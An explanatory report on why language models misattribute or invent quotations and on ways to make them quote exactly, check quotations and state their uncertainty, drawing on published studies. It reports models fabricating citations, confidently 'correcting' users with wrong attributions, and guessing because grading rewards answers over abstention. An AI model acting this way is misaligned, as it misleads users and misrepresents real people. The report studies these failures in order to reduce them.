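Training data can contain the words of a speech without the name of the person who said them. A transcript usually names the speaker once, at the start of a speech that may run for several pages, and developers' software can easily lose that name. If a web page puts speakers in a separate column, a program that extracts the text may drop the column or collect all the names at the end. Some transcripts give only a title, such as "The Chair", and automatic captions often have no speaker labels.

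Splitting can have the same effect. Developers train models on pieces of text with a fixed maximum length, and a long hearing fills several pieces. If a quotation comes $d$ tokens after its speaker's name and the software cuts the text every $L$ tokens from a random starting point, the chance of a cut between them is

$$P(\text{separated})=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{L}\right)$$

A sentence 1,500 tokens into a speech would be separated from the speaker's name at the start 73% of the time with pieces of 2,048 tokens, and 18% of the time with pieces of 8,192. A piece that starts mid-speech may still contain other names, such as that of an opponent the speaker is attacking. The words would then reach the model near the opponent's name but not near the speaker's.

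If this happens often, errors should be more common for sentences far from the speaker's label, and the wrong name should usually belong to someone else in the same transcript. No published study appears to have tested either prediction, so this cause is an inference from how developers prepare data. Longer training pieces should also have made splitting less of a problem, but they don't help when labels were missing from the start.

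The closest evidence comes from fiction. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (Michel, Attali and Epure, 2026) presents software that names the speakers of quotations in novels. In a test on 22 English novels with more than 35,000 quotations, it was right 94.5% of the time. The paper's analysis suggests that the software improved on difficult quotations by tracking references, such as "she", over long stretches of text, so the clue to a speaker is sometimes far from the quotation. But the software had access to the novel's text, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from fragments of a transcript.

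### From the name to the words, but not back

A model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) gives the well-known example of a model that has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often can't answer who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The usual explanation is that models learn by predicting what comes next, so if the son's name always comes before the mother's, training teaches the model to predict her name from his but not the reverse.

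Controlled experiments support this explanation. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that models that had seen related facts in both orders were almost equally accurate in both directions, and ruled out that the models had simply failed to learn what the reverse relationship meant. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that reduce the problem. It concluded that a model answers the reversed question only if its training made it predict the missing name, and that the model seems to store the two directions as separate entries.

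The order in which a document gives the name and the words could therefore matter. A transcript puts the speaker's name before the words, and a book has the author's name on the cover. Both train a model to go from a person to that person's words. Aggregators typically print the quotation first and the name after it, which is the order a model needs to answer "Who said this?" If so, a model would learn to name the speaker of a quotation mostly from the least reliable pages, and primary records would help little. This is a guess from page layouts, and nobody seems to have tested it on quotations. News reports complicate it, because they often put "she said" after the quoted words and the full name somewhere earlier.

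*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a valid question. "Who said this?" usually has one right answer, whereas "What did Churchill say?" has thousands. A model that answers the second question with a different genuine quotation hasn't shown a reversal failure. To test whether a model recalls particular words, the tester has to give it the occasion and the start of the sentence.

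### Recognising a name

Assistants sometimes decline to answer when they don't recognise a person. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the answer changed. They found that "can't answer" features are active by default, causing the model to decline, and that features for a familiar person suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, it replied that Batkin plays chess.

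The switch can also go wrong by itself, because a model can recognise a name without remembering anything about the person. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about a less familiar researcher. It also declined the Karpathy question when the researchers suppressed its features for familiar names. The error closely resembles a misattributed quotation, in which a real text is credited to a plausible but wrong person.

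Errors should then peak among moderately well-known people. A model would decline to quote an unknown local councillor and would reproduce real lines by Lincoln, but it might recognise the name of a former junior minister without having learned anything she said. A design that compares only famous and little-known speakers, like the one for 40 scientists and 40 politicians, would need a third group in between to detect this peak.

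Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short questions. None of these examples involved a quotation, and the mechanism for declining may differ in newer models. Still, the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing the features, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

### Sounding like the speaker

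If a model has started to answer but has no exact wording to reproduce, it can combine the speaker's usual topics and phrasing into a new sentence. Invented quotations can therefore be as convincing as the imitations Herbold and colleagues tested.

Niimi's references show how such a combination can happen. GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent marketing paper whose journal, some authors and part of the title came from real publications. In another case, it mixed up two real papers with the same lead author and almost identical titles, and added a subtitle that belonged to neither. It made this error even though one of the papers had more than 19,000 citations. A politician who gives nearly the same speech in twenty towns also produces overlapping texts. If the mechanism is the same, many false quotations should contain real fragments from several speeches. Testers can check this by searching the politician's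 speeches for short runs of words from the false quotations. They also need to search other speakers' records, because many politicians use phrases such as "hard-working families".

Imitation could also lead a model to misassign real quotations. If a sentence sounds more like someone other than its speaker, a model with a weak memory of the source may attribute it to that other person. Fictional characters are useful for testing this because scripts show who said each line and the characters have well-known personalities.

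### The reassigned line from *Seinfeld*

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a July 2026 post by the blogger shubhamg, reports a test of this kind on Claude models. The blogger fixed the questions, predictions and grading rules before collecting any data, then ran about 2,250 queries, most of them with search off. The central question concerned a 1995 episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry, the main character, is dating a police officer and has to take a lie-detector test after he denies watching the soap opera *Melrose Place*. His friend George, the show's habitual liar, tells him, "It's not a lie if you believe it."

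When a message full of typing errors correctly described Jerry as the one hiding his taste in television, Claude Opus 4.8 "corrected" the user by saying that George took the test and giving George's line to Jerry. It wrongly corrected the user in 19 of 30 attempts (63%). Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released just before publication, did so in 2 of 30 (7%), and Claude Fable 5 in none. When shubhamg asked Opus 4.8 directly who took the test, it was wrong only once in 180 attempts. It could recall the fact but often failed to use it when the question was confused.

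These rates measure how often the model gave the test to the wrong character, not how often it misassigned the line. shubhamg reports that the model gave the line to Jerry, Kramer, Elaine and once Jerry's mother, but gives no overall rate. A separate result suggests that models may get quotations wrong more often than the events around them. In one batch of five answers about the sitcom *Friends*, Fable 5 got the main event right but gave the line "I stepped up!" to the wrong character in four.

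The proposed explanation is that a model defends whichever version of a memory comes most easily, either because people have retold it more often or because it suits the character. The study never ran its planned comparison with questions that had no tempting wrong answer, so it doesn't show whether the temptation caused the errors. shubhamg also couldn't count the retellings, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training data. Claude Sonnet 5's similar errors fit the explanation poorly, because it gave the story to Elaine or Kramer, neither of whom is the show's liar.

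The results also call for caution because most of the large effect comes from this one question, and the tests with messy wording were exploratory additions to the original plan. A simpler grading program that looked for characters' names had produced about ten false findings. Claude models then did much of the grading, and the blogger spot-checked their work.

The study also included eight questions about real people, and no model swapped their roles. That is reassuring about false accusations, such as calling a whistleblower a criminal. But it doesn't contradict the high rate of wrong attributions in AttriBench, because the eight questions were about what people did, not what they said.

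### Training that rewards a guess

Two other models in the same test lacked the fact. When asked who took the lie-detector test, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer all 36 times, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the wrong character all 36 times. Lacking a fact can't by itself explain a wrong answer, because Haiku also lacked it but gave no wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess had a 10% chance of being right for each of 500 obscure quotations, guessing every time would earn 50 points on average and misattribute about 450 quotations, while abstaining every time would earn no points. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, so developers who choose and adjust their models to do well on such tests will favour guessing. Penalising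 wrong answers would remove that incentive.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave only partial credit. Permission to abstain may not be enough to stop models from guessing. The paper also reports that DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

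The mathematics of the incentive is simple and correct, but it is less certain how much the incentive contributes to real misquotations, because a survey of tests doesn't show how developers used them. A convincing experiment would train two copies of one model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare how often they misquote people. The difference between Haiku and Sonnet is consistent with this account, but they differ in many other ways.

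### Searching the training data

For some open models, anyone can check whether a false quotation was in the training data by using Infini-gram, a search system built on an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all the occurrences of a phrase are next to one another. Infini-gram finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion tokens. The number of entries from the first to the last is the number of times the phrase occurs.

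*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended this to whole answers. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks the documents by how well they match. A user who sees a suspicious quotation can open the documents and see whose name appears next to it.

Exact matching works poorly when the model has changed the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages longer than about 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because the new names broke each passage into short pieces that appeared in many documents. Altered words in a quotation would cause the same problem. A tester can partly get around this by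 searching separately for the most distinctive phrases.

Both tools also need the complete training data, which the developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't release. A search of Dolma or another public collection can show that a misquotation was common on the web, but not that a closed model learned it there.

### Separating copied errors from invented ones

An experiment could start with an open model whose training data is searchable. Testers would ask it to name speakers and supply quotations with search off, collect the errors, and look up each one:

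| What the training data contain | Likely origin of the error |
|---|---|
| The words, next to the wrong name | Copied from a false credit |
| The words, next to the right name only | The model made the wrong link |
| The words, with no speaker nearby | Missing label, or a guess from style |
| Only short fragments of the words | Altered or combined from several texts |
| Neither the words nor distinctive fragments | Invented |

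Finding the quoted words near the wrong name doesn't prove that the model copied the error, since famous names appear near all kinds of text. The testers therefore need to repeat the search for each error with a different, equally famous name. Suppose 60% of the wrong names and 15% of the comparison names appear near the words. If names the model didn't copy also match by chance 15% of the time, the share of errors that were copied, $c$, satisfies $0.60=c+0.15(1-c)$, so $c$ is about 53%.

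Even this can't establish what would have happened without the false pages. For that, the testers have to control the training. They could write 500 new quotations, assign each to one of 1,000 made-up speakers, and continue training the model on short documents that contain them:

| Quotations | Documents with the right speaker | Documents with a wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 each | None |
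| 100 | 30 each | 30 each, always the same name |
| 100 | 30 each | 900 each, always the same name |
| 100 | 30 each | 900 each, spread over 45 names |
| 100 | None | None |

The experiment requires 195,000 documents. When the model names the planted wrong speaker, it almost certainly copied the error, because a random guess among the 1,000 names would match a single planted name only 0.1% of the time. With 45 planted names, the chance of a match rises to 4.5%, so that group needs a small correction. Any name the model gives for the 100 quotations it never saw is invented. If frequency determines which name the model gives, it should mostly name the planted speaker in the third group but the right speaker in the fourth, although both groups contain 900 false credits per quotation.

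The same method could provide the missing evidence on transcripts and word order. Using additional quotations, the testers would remove the speaker's name, place it 1,500 tokens before the quotation, or move it from before the quotation to after it, while keeping the number of documents constant. They should repeat the training several times with the documents in a different order each time, and keep the trained models private so that the false attributions don't spread.

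## Making models copy quotations from sources

Developers can ask a model to use a source's wording, train it to do so, put the source in its input, or have software insert the quoted words. Each method controls the wording more strictly than the one before. Most current models copy short passages almost perfectly when prompted to. They have more trouble choosing a passage that supports the answer, and they can still attribute an exact quotation to the wrong person.

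### Asking for a source's wording

In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) tested the simplest method, which is to add an instruction to each question, such as "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." The models answered from memory, and the researchers hoped the instruction would make them reproduce more of the text they had learned from Wikipedia.

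To measure the effect, they devised the QUIP score, short for Quoted Information Precision. It is the share of an answer's 25-character runs (about five words each) that appear exactly in a chosen collection of text. For an answer $Y$ and a collection $C$,

$$\text{QUIP}(Y;C)=\frac{\text{25-character runs of }Y\text{ that appear in }C}{\text{all 25-character runs of }Y}$$

A 100-character quotation contains 76 runs of 25 characters. Changing one letter near the middle breaks 25 of them, so the score drops to about 67%, whether or not the meaning changes. Text that quotes nothing also scores above zero, because common phrases appear in many texts. Wikipedia pages scored 99.9%, but random documents from the Pile, a large collection of training text, scored 17%.

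The prompts raised QUIP scores by 5% to 105%, depending on the model and the questions. The gains for ChatGPT were small. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8 to 34.3 and its share of correct answers from 32.9% to 34.8%. A prompt ending "Here's a direct quote:" added very little copied text, raising the score to 33.8, and cut the share of correct answers to 27.6%.

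Weller and colleagues also checked samples of answers by hand and found false content in 20% of those with QUIP scores below 0.25 and in 6% of those above 0.75. Copying may not be what made the answers more accurate, since a model may both copy more and make fewer errors on subjects that its training data covers well. The score also doesn't depend on who said the words. If a model attributes a sentence of Churchill's to Einstein, the sentence still gets the full score as long as it appears somewhere in Wikipedia.

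### Training a model to prefer copied text

*Verifiable by Design* (Zhang, Marone and colleagues, 2024) presents Quote-Tuning, a method that uses the QUIP score as a training signal and so needs no human labels. The developer has the model answer each question several times, then picks two answers of similar length, one with a clearly higher score than the other. Further training makes the higher-scoring answer more probable and the lower-scoring one less probable.

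On Natural Questions, Quote-Tuning raised the QUIP score of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model, from 34.9 to 54.5. An "according to" prompt raised it to 36.2. Generating 32 answers and keeping the one with the highest score reached 50.4 but required much more computation. When the base version of the model continued Wikipedia passages, Quote-Tuning raised its score from 25.7 to 59.2. The gain was smaller for the newer Llama 3.1 8B, whose score rose from 33.0 to 43.0.

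Copying can help a model get facts right. In one example, the original model was asked which player had won the most NBA Most Valuable Player awards. It named LeBron James, with four, but then mentioned players with five. After Quote-Tuning, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, largely in Wikipedia's words.

But the score doesn't distinguish one long copied passage from many short ones, as Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge. A model could splice fragments of three speeches into a sentence nobody said and still score well. The score also doesn't identify the source of the copied text, so a reader has to search for it. The results are for old models, and nobody seems to have tested either method on quotations from named people. Newer systems mostly give the model the source text instead of relying on its memory.

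### Putting the source in the prompt

*Verifiable by Construction*, a test of medical answers by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is the best recent evidence on how well models copy quotations when prompted to. The 14 models had the relevant guideline sections in their input. For 11 of them, at least 94% of the quotations matched the source, allowing for formatting and marked omissions. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 100%. The other three, all smaller models, reached 66% to 79%.

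The instruction may matter as much as the model. GPT-5.4 scored 97% in that test, but fewer than half of its quotations from parents were verbatim in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*. That paper's prompt asked for concerns drawn from the parent's own words but didn't require exact quotations. The comparison is weak evidence, because the source texts differed and DeepSeek-V3.2 copied 95% of its quotations exactly under the same instruction. Still, a developer who wants exact words should ask for them explicitly.

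Longer passages are harder for models to copy. *TimeStampEval* (2025) describes a project that asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. GPT-5 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but it sometimes joined sentences that weren't next to each other in the transcript, so a reader would take the result for one continuous statement.

An exact quotation may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. In the medical test, quotations fully supported only 38% of the claims for which Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation, and 79% for GPT-5 mini, the best model on this measure. In one case, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but the quotation didn't include when to start. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections the model had received. When another model searched those sections for support, the share of all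 Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%. A model would make the same error with a politician if it wrote that a minister promised tax cuts by 2028 but quoted her saying only "we will cut taxes".

A citation also doesn't prove that the model used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the appearance of the same name in both the question and the document strongly influenced whether the model added a citation. If other models work similarly, an assistant could produce a politician's words from memory and cite an article only because it mentions her.

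The false quotations that Ars Technica attributed to Scott Shambaugh may be a case of a model misquoting a source that was in its input. Shambaugh had guessed that an AI tool couldn't open his blog. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reproduces a different account from the reporter, Benj Edwards. Edwards said he tried a tool based on Anthropic's Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material". When it refused to process the post, which described harassment, he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. If the false quotations came from that conversation, ChatGPT had the correct wording in its input.

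### GopherCite and constrained copying

Software can also restrict what a model is able to write inside quotation marks. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, did this with GopherCite, a system built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. It answers a question in four steps:

1. Google Search finds documents about the question.
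2. The model writes a claim, the title of a document and a supporting quotation, with special symbols between them.
3. While the model writes the quotation, software can limit it to words that continue a passage in that document.
4. A second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores up to 64 candidates, and the system shows the best one.

The researchers taught Gopher this format by training it on examples of its own output that people had picked out as good. Even without the restriction in step 3, the trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time. Human raters judged answers from the best versions plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that needed an explanation.

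The restriction guarantees that a quotation matches the source's wording, but it doesn't help the model choose a good passage. Menick and colleagues also tried it on Gopher without the special training, and only 21% of the answers to questions that needed an explanation were plausible and supported. The figure was 42% when Gopher wrote its answers freely and software then looked for the most similar sentences in the documents.

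An answer can be false even when a quotation supports it. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It had no way to reject unreliable websites, and it could pick an unrepresentative quotation even from a reliable one.

GopherCite's models are now obsolete, but researchers are still working on controlling the copying step. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce long passages from contracts, scientific papers, computer code and random strings. Three small open models gave exactly the right text 52% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, did so only 56% of the time on the contracts. Answers also failed if they contained the wrong clause or stopped in the wrong place, so these figures don't measure how often the models altered the wording.

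The researchers found that a model copying text usually scores the correct next token far above the alternatives, and that errors cluster where the gap is small. Their software, CopyGen, proposes a stretch of source text, checks the model's score for each token after applying a learned correction, and outputs the text up to the first token that fails. This raised the average from 52% to 70%, and from 91% to 95% for models already trained on the task.

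Simpler rules didn't help. Allowing only text that continued the source left the average at 52%, and always copying the longest match lowered it to 26%, because neither rule identified where the requested passage started and ended. In one example, a model copied the first sentence of a laboratory procedure and stopped, although the passage continued. The same error in quoting a politician could omit a condition in the second sentence that is needed to represent the first fairly.

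### Letting software insert the words

In a stricter design, the model never writes the quotation. Software divides the sources into numbered passages, the model returns the number of the passage to quote, and the software inserts the stored words. Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing a version of this in April 2024 under the name "Deterministic Quoting". *QUILL*'s database method is less strict because it retrieves a stored quotation but relies on the model to copy it.

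The system should also reject any passage number that doesn't exist. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) describes a research assistant with such a rule. The assistant can cite only passages in the evidence it has collected for the current question. If a citation fails, it searches once more for relevant evidence, and if that fails too, it declines to answer.

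These designs prevent altered wording, but the model can still select the wrong passage. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers using only exact extracts. They tested several models on 100 question-passage pairs in which people had marked the words that helped answer the question. The best model, a small one trained for the task, found about 45% of the marked words, and about 65% of the words it selected were marked. The paper's title describes the work as "hallucination-free question answering", which is true only of the wording.

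The model must also select nothing when a passage is irrelevant. The researchers judged 53 of the 100 passages irrelevant. The best model selected nothing from 60 passages. Mistral Small, a general-purpose model whose prompt encouraged broad selection, selected nothing from only 35, so it extracted text from at least 18 irrelevant passages. A reader who asked what a senator thinks about nuclear power could get her exact words on wind farms. The percentages are rough because the test had only 20 questions and the researchers labeled the passages themselves.

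Requiring more precise citations can also make a model worse at finding the right documents. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) presents FullCite, a method that makes a model name both a document and the exact words within it. One of the tested models' scores for finding the right words rose from 6 to 24 out of 100, but its score for finding the right documents fell from 58 to 49.

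Some companies now sell exact-span citations as a feature. Anthropic's *Citations* describes one for developers who use Claude through its API. Software splits the supplied documents into sentences, and Claude's answer comes with pointers to the source sentences for each claim. The feature extracts the cited text from the document and guarantees that each pointer leads to a valid place in it. Anthropic states that in its own tests the feature produced more of the right citations and fewer wrong ones than prompting did.

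The guarantee covers the cited text, not the sentences Claude writes around it. Those sentences can still contain altered words in quotation marks. A developer who needs exact quotations should display the extracted text as the quotation, and either check any other quoted text in the answer or remove its quotation marks.

Dividing the source by speaker can also reduce misattribution. For transcripts, Anthropic recommends custom blocks, which the feature doesn't split further. If each block contains one speaker's turn and the developer stores that person's name with it, software can insert the name along with the words. The model then can't change the name attached to the quotation, although it may still attribute the words to someone else in its own sentences.

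Whole sentences can mislead too. Suppose a politician says, "Of course the hospital is safe. That's what they told us last time." A feature that returns only the first sentence would copy her words exactly but reverse her meaning. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examines similar distortions in search-based answers, where a claim comes from a real source but loses an important qualifier or is reversed. It uses a five-level scale because labeling claims only "supported" or "unsupported" hides such cases.

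No copying method can correct a false source, such as the fake news report about Igor Grosu, or an error in an automatic transcript. Developers can reduce both risks by limiting sources to official transcripts, recordings with checked captions and the speaker's own publications, but the system will then find fewer quotations.

### Checking quotations after generation

A developer who can't use software-inserted quotations can check the model's quotations before the reader sees them. Even a system that inserts exact words needs the last two steps:

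1. Extract each quotation, the name it is credited to and the sentence around it.
2. Search for the words in the sources the model received.
3. Compare the wording, using the same rules for formatting, ellipses and brackets as in scoring.
4. Find out who is speaking at that point in the source, and whether that person is quoting somebody else.
5. Read the sentences before and after, then keep the quotation, turn it into a paraphrase or remove it.

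Ordinary text search should do step 2, because a language model can fail to notice that quoted words are missing from the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could spot legal citations that pointed to the wrong page. In 92% of the difficult cases where GPT-5 had accepted a bad citation and the text contained a verbatim quotation, the quoted words weren't on the cited page. A simple search would have caught these errors.

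Step 4 is harder to automate. If a transcript labels each turn, software can read the speaker's name from the label, but it needs a list of who held which office to match titles to people. In a news article, a model can suggest the speaker, but a person should check unclear cases.

In an invented panel discussion about a city's flood barrier, a moderator asks two engineers, Amara Osei and Lena Brandt, how long the barrier will last. Osei answers, "I expect it to last until 2060." Brandt replies, "I disagree with Dr Osei. The barrier will fail within twenty years unless the city raises it." A user then asks an assistant for Osei's opinion, and the assistant writes that Osei warned that "the barrier will fail within twenty years".

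The search finds the seven quoted words in the transcript, in the right order, so the wording passes. If the software looked only for the nearest name, it would also accept Dr Osei as the speaker, because Brandt says "Dr Osei" immediately before the quoted sentence. The label on the turn shows that Brandt was speaking. The surrounding text shows a second error, since the assistant left out her condition, "unless the city raises it".

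Changing the name to Brandt wouldn't fix the answer, because the user asked about Osei and the quotation would still leave out Brandt's condition. The system should replace the quotation with Osei's own sentence. If the user had asked what the panel thought, the system could keep Brandt's words, with her name and the full condition.

The right action depends on what the check finds:

| Finding | Action |
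|---|---|
| Exact words, right speaker, fair cut | Keep |
| Different wording, but the source supports the point | Paraphrase without quotation marks |
| Exact words, wrong speaker | Correct the name if the answer still makes sense; otherwise remove |
| Exact words, but the cut changes the meaning | Restore the missing words or paraphrase the whole passage |
| No matching passage | Remove |

To paraphrase fairly, the system has to write the paraphrase from the source passage, then check that the passage supports it. Deleting the quotation marks isn't enough. Perplexity's altered quotation from the European Parliament, for example, would have misstated the Parliament's position even without them.

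### Testing whether a method works

A fair test runs every method on the same questions and the same retrieved documents, first with the check off and then with it on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues fixed the documents so that differences between models couldn't come from the search. The search they chose had found the section each question was based on about 92% of the time. Testers should then repeat the test with live search, because users will also encounter search failures.

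The sources should include panels, hearings and articles with several speakers. A few should contain quotations that the testers know to be false. Human judges have to compare the final answers with the primary record to catch any false quotations that a system copies.

Models may make too few errors on their own to show what the check misses, so testers can plant more, as Liu and colleagues did in legal briefs. They used a language model to alter quotations and made each change consistently throughout a brief, so that a checker couldn't find the error without looking at the source, just by noticing that two mentions of the same case disagreed. The planted errors should include altered words, words from another person on the same panel, misleading cuts and quotations with no source. If the check detects about 90% of a given type, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about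 384 independent examples of the type.

The test also needs many genuine quotations, especially ones that a crude check would reject, such as those with line breaks left over from a PDF or ellipses that don't distort the source. In the medical test, a check that required a character-for-character match would have rejected 15% of the quotations from GLM-4.7-Flash, one of the smaller models, only because of formatting differences.

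Suppose a model produces 1,000 quotations, of which 120 are false. A lenient check catches 90% of the false quotations and removes 5% of the genuine ones. A strict check catches 95% of the false quotations but removes 25% of the genuine ones.

| Result | No check | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| False quotations left | 120 | 12 | 6 |
| Genuine quotations left | 880 | 836 | 660 |
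| Genuine quotations wrongly removed | 0 | 44 | 220 |
| Share of remaining quotations that are false | 12% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

The strict check has the lower error rate, but it removes 176 more genuine quotations to catch six more false ones. A newspaper might accept that if an editor can restore genuine quotations by hand. The lenient check is probably better for a research assistant that is supposed to find what a scientist wrote. A check that removed every quotation would leave no errors, so testers should always report how many genuine quotations remain.

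Evaluators should calculate the final error rate from the model's natural output, because planting errors makes false quotations artificially common. They should also report the number of quotations per answer before the check, since a prompt that requires exact wording may make the model quote less. They should count a paraphrase as a success only if the source supports it. Otherwise, a system could turn every false quotation into a false paraphrase and appear to have solved the problem.

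## Getting models to say when they are unsure who said it

A model that answers from memory has no source to check a quotation against, so it can only state how sure it is or decline to answer. A single confidence score isn't enough for a quotation, because the user needs to know which part is in doubt.

### Three separate doubts

People agree that Neil Armstrong spoke the famous line on the moon, but disagree about whether he said "a man" or "man". The wording of the line about insanity is fairly stable, but people doubt that Einstein said it. When a quotation is attributed to a little-known minister, it may be unclear whether she ever made such a remark.

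| Question | Error if the answer is no | Where to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a real remark behind these words? | Fabricated quotation | Quotations the model supplies |
| Is the wording exact? | Altered quotation | Supplied quotations with a real remark behind them |
| Did the named person say it? | Misattributed quotation | Quotations the tester shows, and real ones the model supplies |

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that a remark is real, a 70% chance that the wording is exact if the remark is real, and a 95% chance that the speaker is right if both are true. The whole quotation then has a $0.9\times0.7\times0.95$, or about 60%, chance of being right. A user who sees only "60%" can't tell what to do about it. The separate figures show that the wording is the least certain part, so the model should paraphrase. If the 95% figure also holds for a paraphrase, the paraphrase has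 about an 86% chance of being right.

### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. To apply this to quotations, testers collect a confidence figure with each answer, sort the answers into bands, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share that were right. Here is an invented result for 400 answers to "Who said this?":

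| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right speaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49% | 100 | 30% | 40% | 10 points too low |
| 50–79% | 100 | 65% | 55% | 10 points too high |
| 80–100% | 200 | 90% | 75% | 15 points too high |

The usual summary, called expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each band by its number of answers:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

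Here it is $0.25\times10+0.25\times10+0.5\times15=12.5$ percentage points. Comparing only the overall averages (69% confidence, 61% accuracy) would give just 7.5 points, because the underconfident band cancels part of the overconfidence. Each band also needs enough answers. With 100 independent answers, chance alone can move a band's accuracy by about 10 points either way, so only the gap in the top band is clearly larger than chance would explain.

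Confidence figures can have a low calibration error and still be useless for deciding which quotations to trust. For example, a model that is right about 61% of the time would have almost no calibration error if it gave 61% for every quotation. Testers should also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the answers perfectly.

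Testers can use the same calculation for all three doubts, but they have to grade each one separately. When they grade exact wording, they leave out quotations with no real remark behind them. When they grade whether a quotation is genuine, some will remain "not found". If a band of 100 quotations contains 75 genuine ones, 15 false ones and 10 that nobody could trace, its accuracy is between 75% and 85%, and testers should publish both figures.

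### Where the confidence figure comes from

*Asking for a confidence score* is the simplest method and works with any chatbot. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried it on short trivia questions with twelve versions of four small open models. Most of the scores were close to the maximum, although the models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer. The scores also had little to do with whether the models chose to answer. When the prompt told them to answer only above a certain confidence, they answered just 6 percentage points more often if their score was above that level than if it was below.

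*Token probabilities* come from inside the model. If the tester asks who said a sentence, the probability of the tokens in a name shows how strongly the model favours that name. This works less well when the model supplies the quotation, because it could choose from thousands of genuine ones, so even a genuine quotation has a low probability. The tester can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".

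Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Moon tested four model families and found that training on preferred answers increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions in all of them, by 9 points on average, while accuracy barely changed.

Testers can correct the scores with a sample of questions whose answers they know. If answers with a raw score of 95% are right 70% of the time, software reports 70%. The sample has to resemble the real questions. When Moon corrected the scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the models answered too often and did worse than if they had never answered. A correction based on Churchill's famous lines would probably fail in the same way on remarks by backbenchers.

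*Agreement* needs no access to the model's internals. The tester asks the same question several times and counts how often the answers match. *Semantic entropy* refines this by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If ten answers name Abba Eban six times, Churchill three times and Benjamin Franklin once, the entropy is 1.3 bits. It would be 0 if all ten named one person and 3.3 if they named ten different people. Grouping by meaning works for names, because "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" belong together, but not for exact wording. If the model quotes Eban's remark about exhausting all other resources in ten slightly different ways, the entropy is zero because all ten mean the same thing, but at most one version can match the record of a given speech. To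 measure uncertainty about the wording, testers should group only identical texts.

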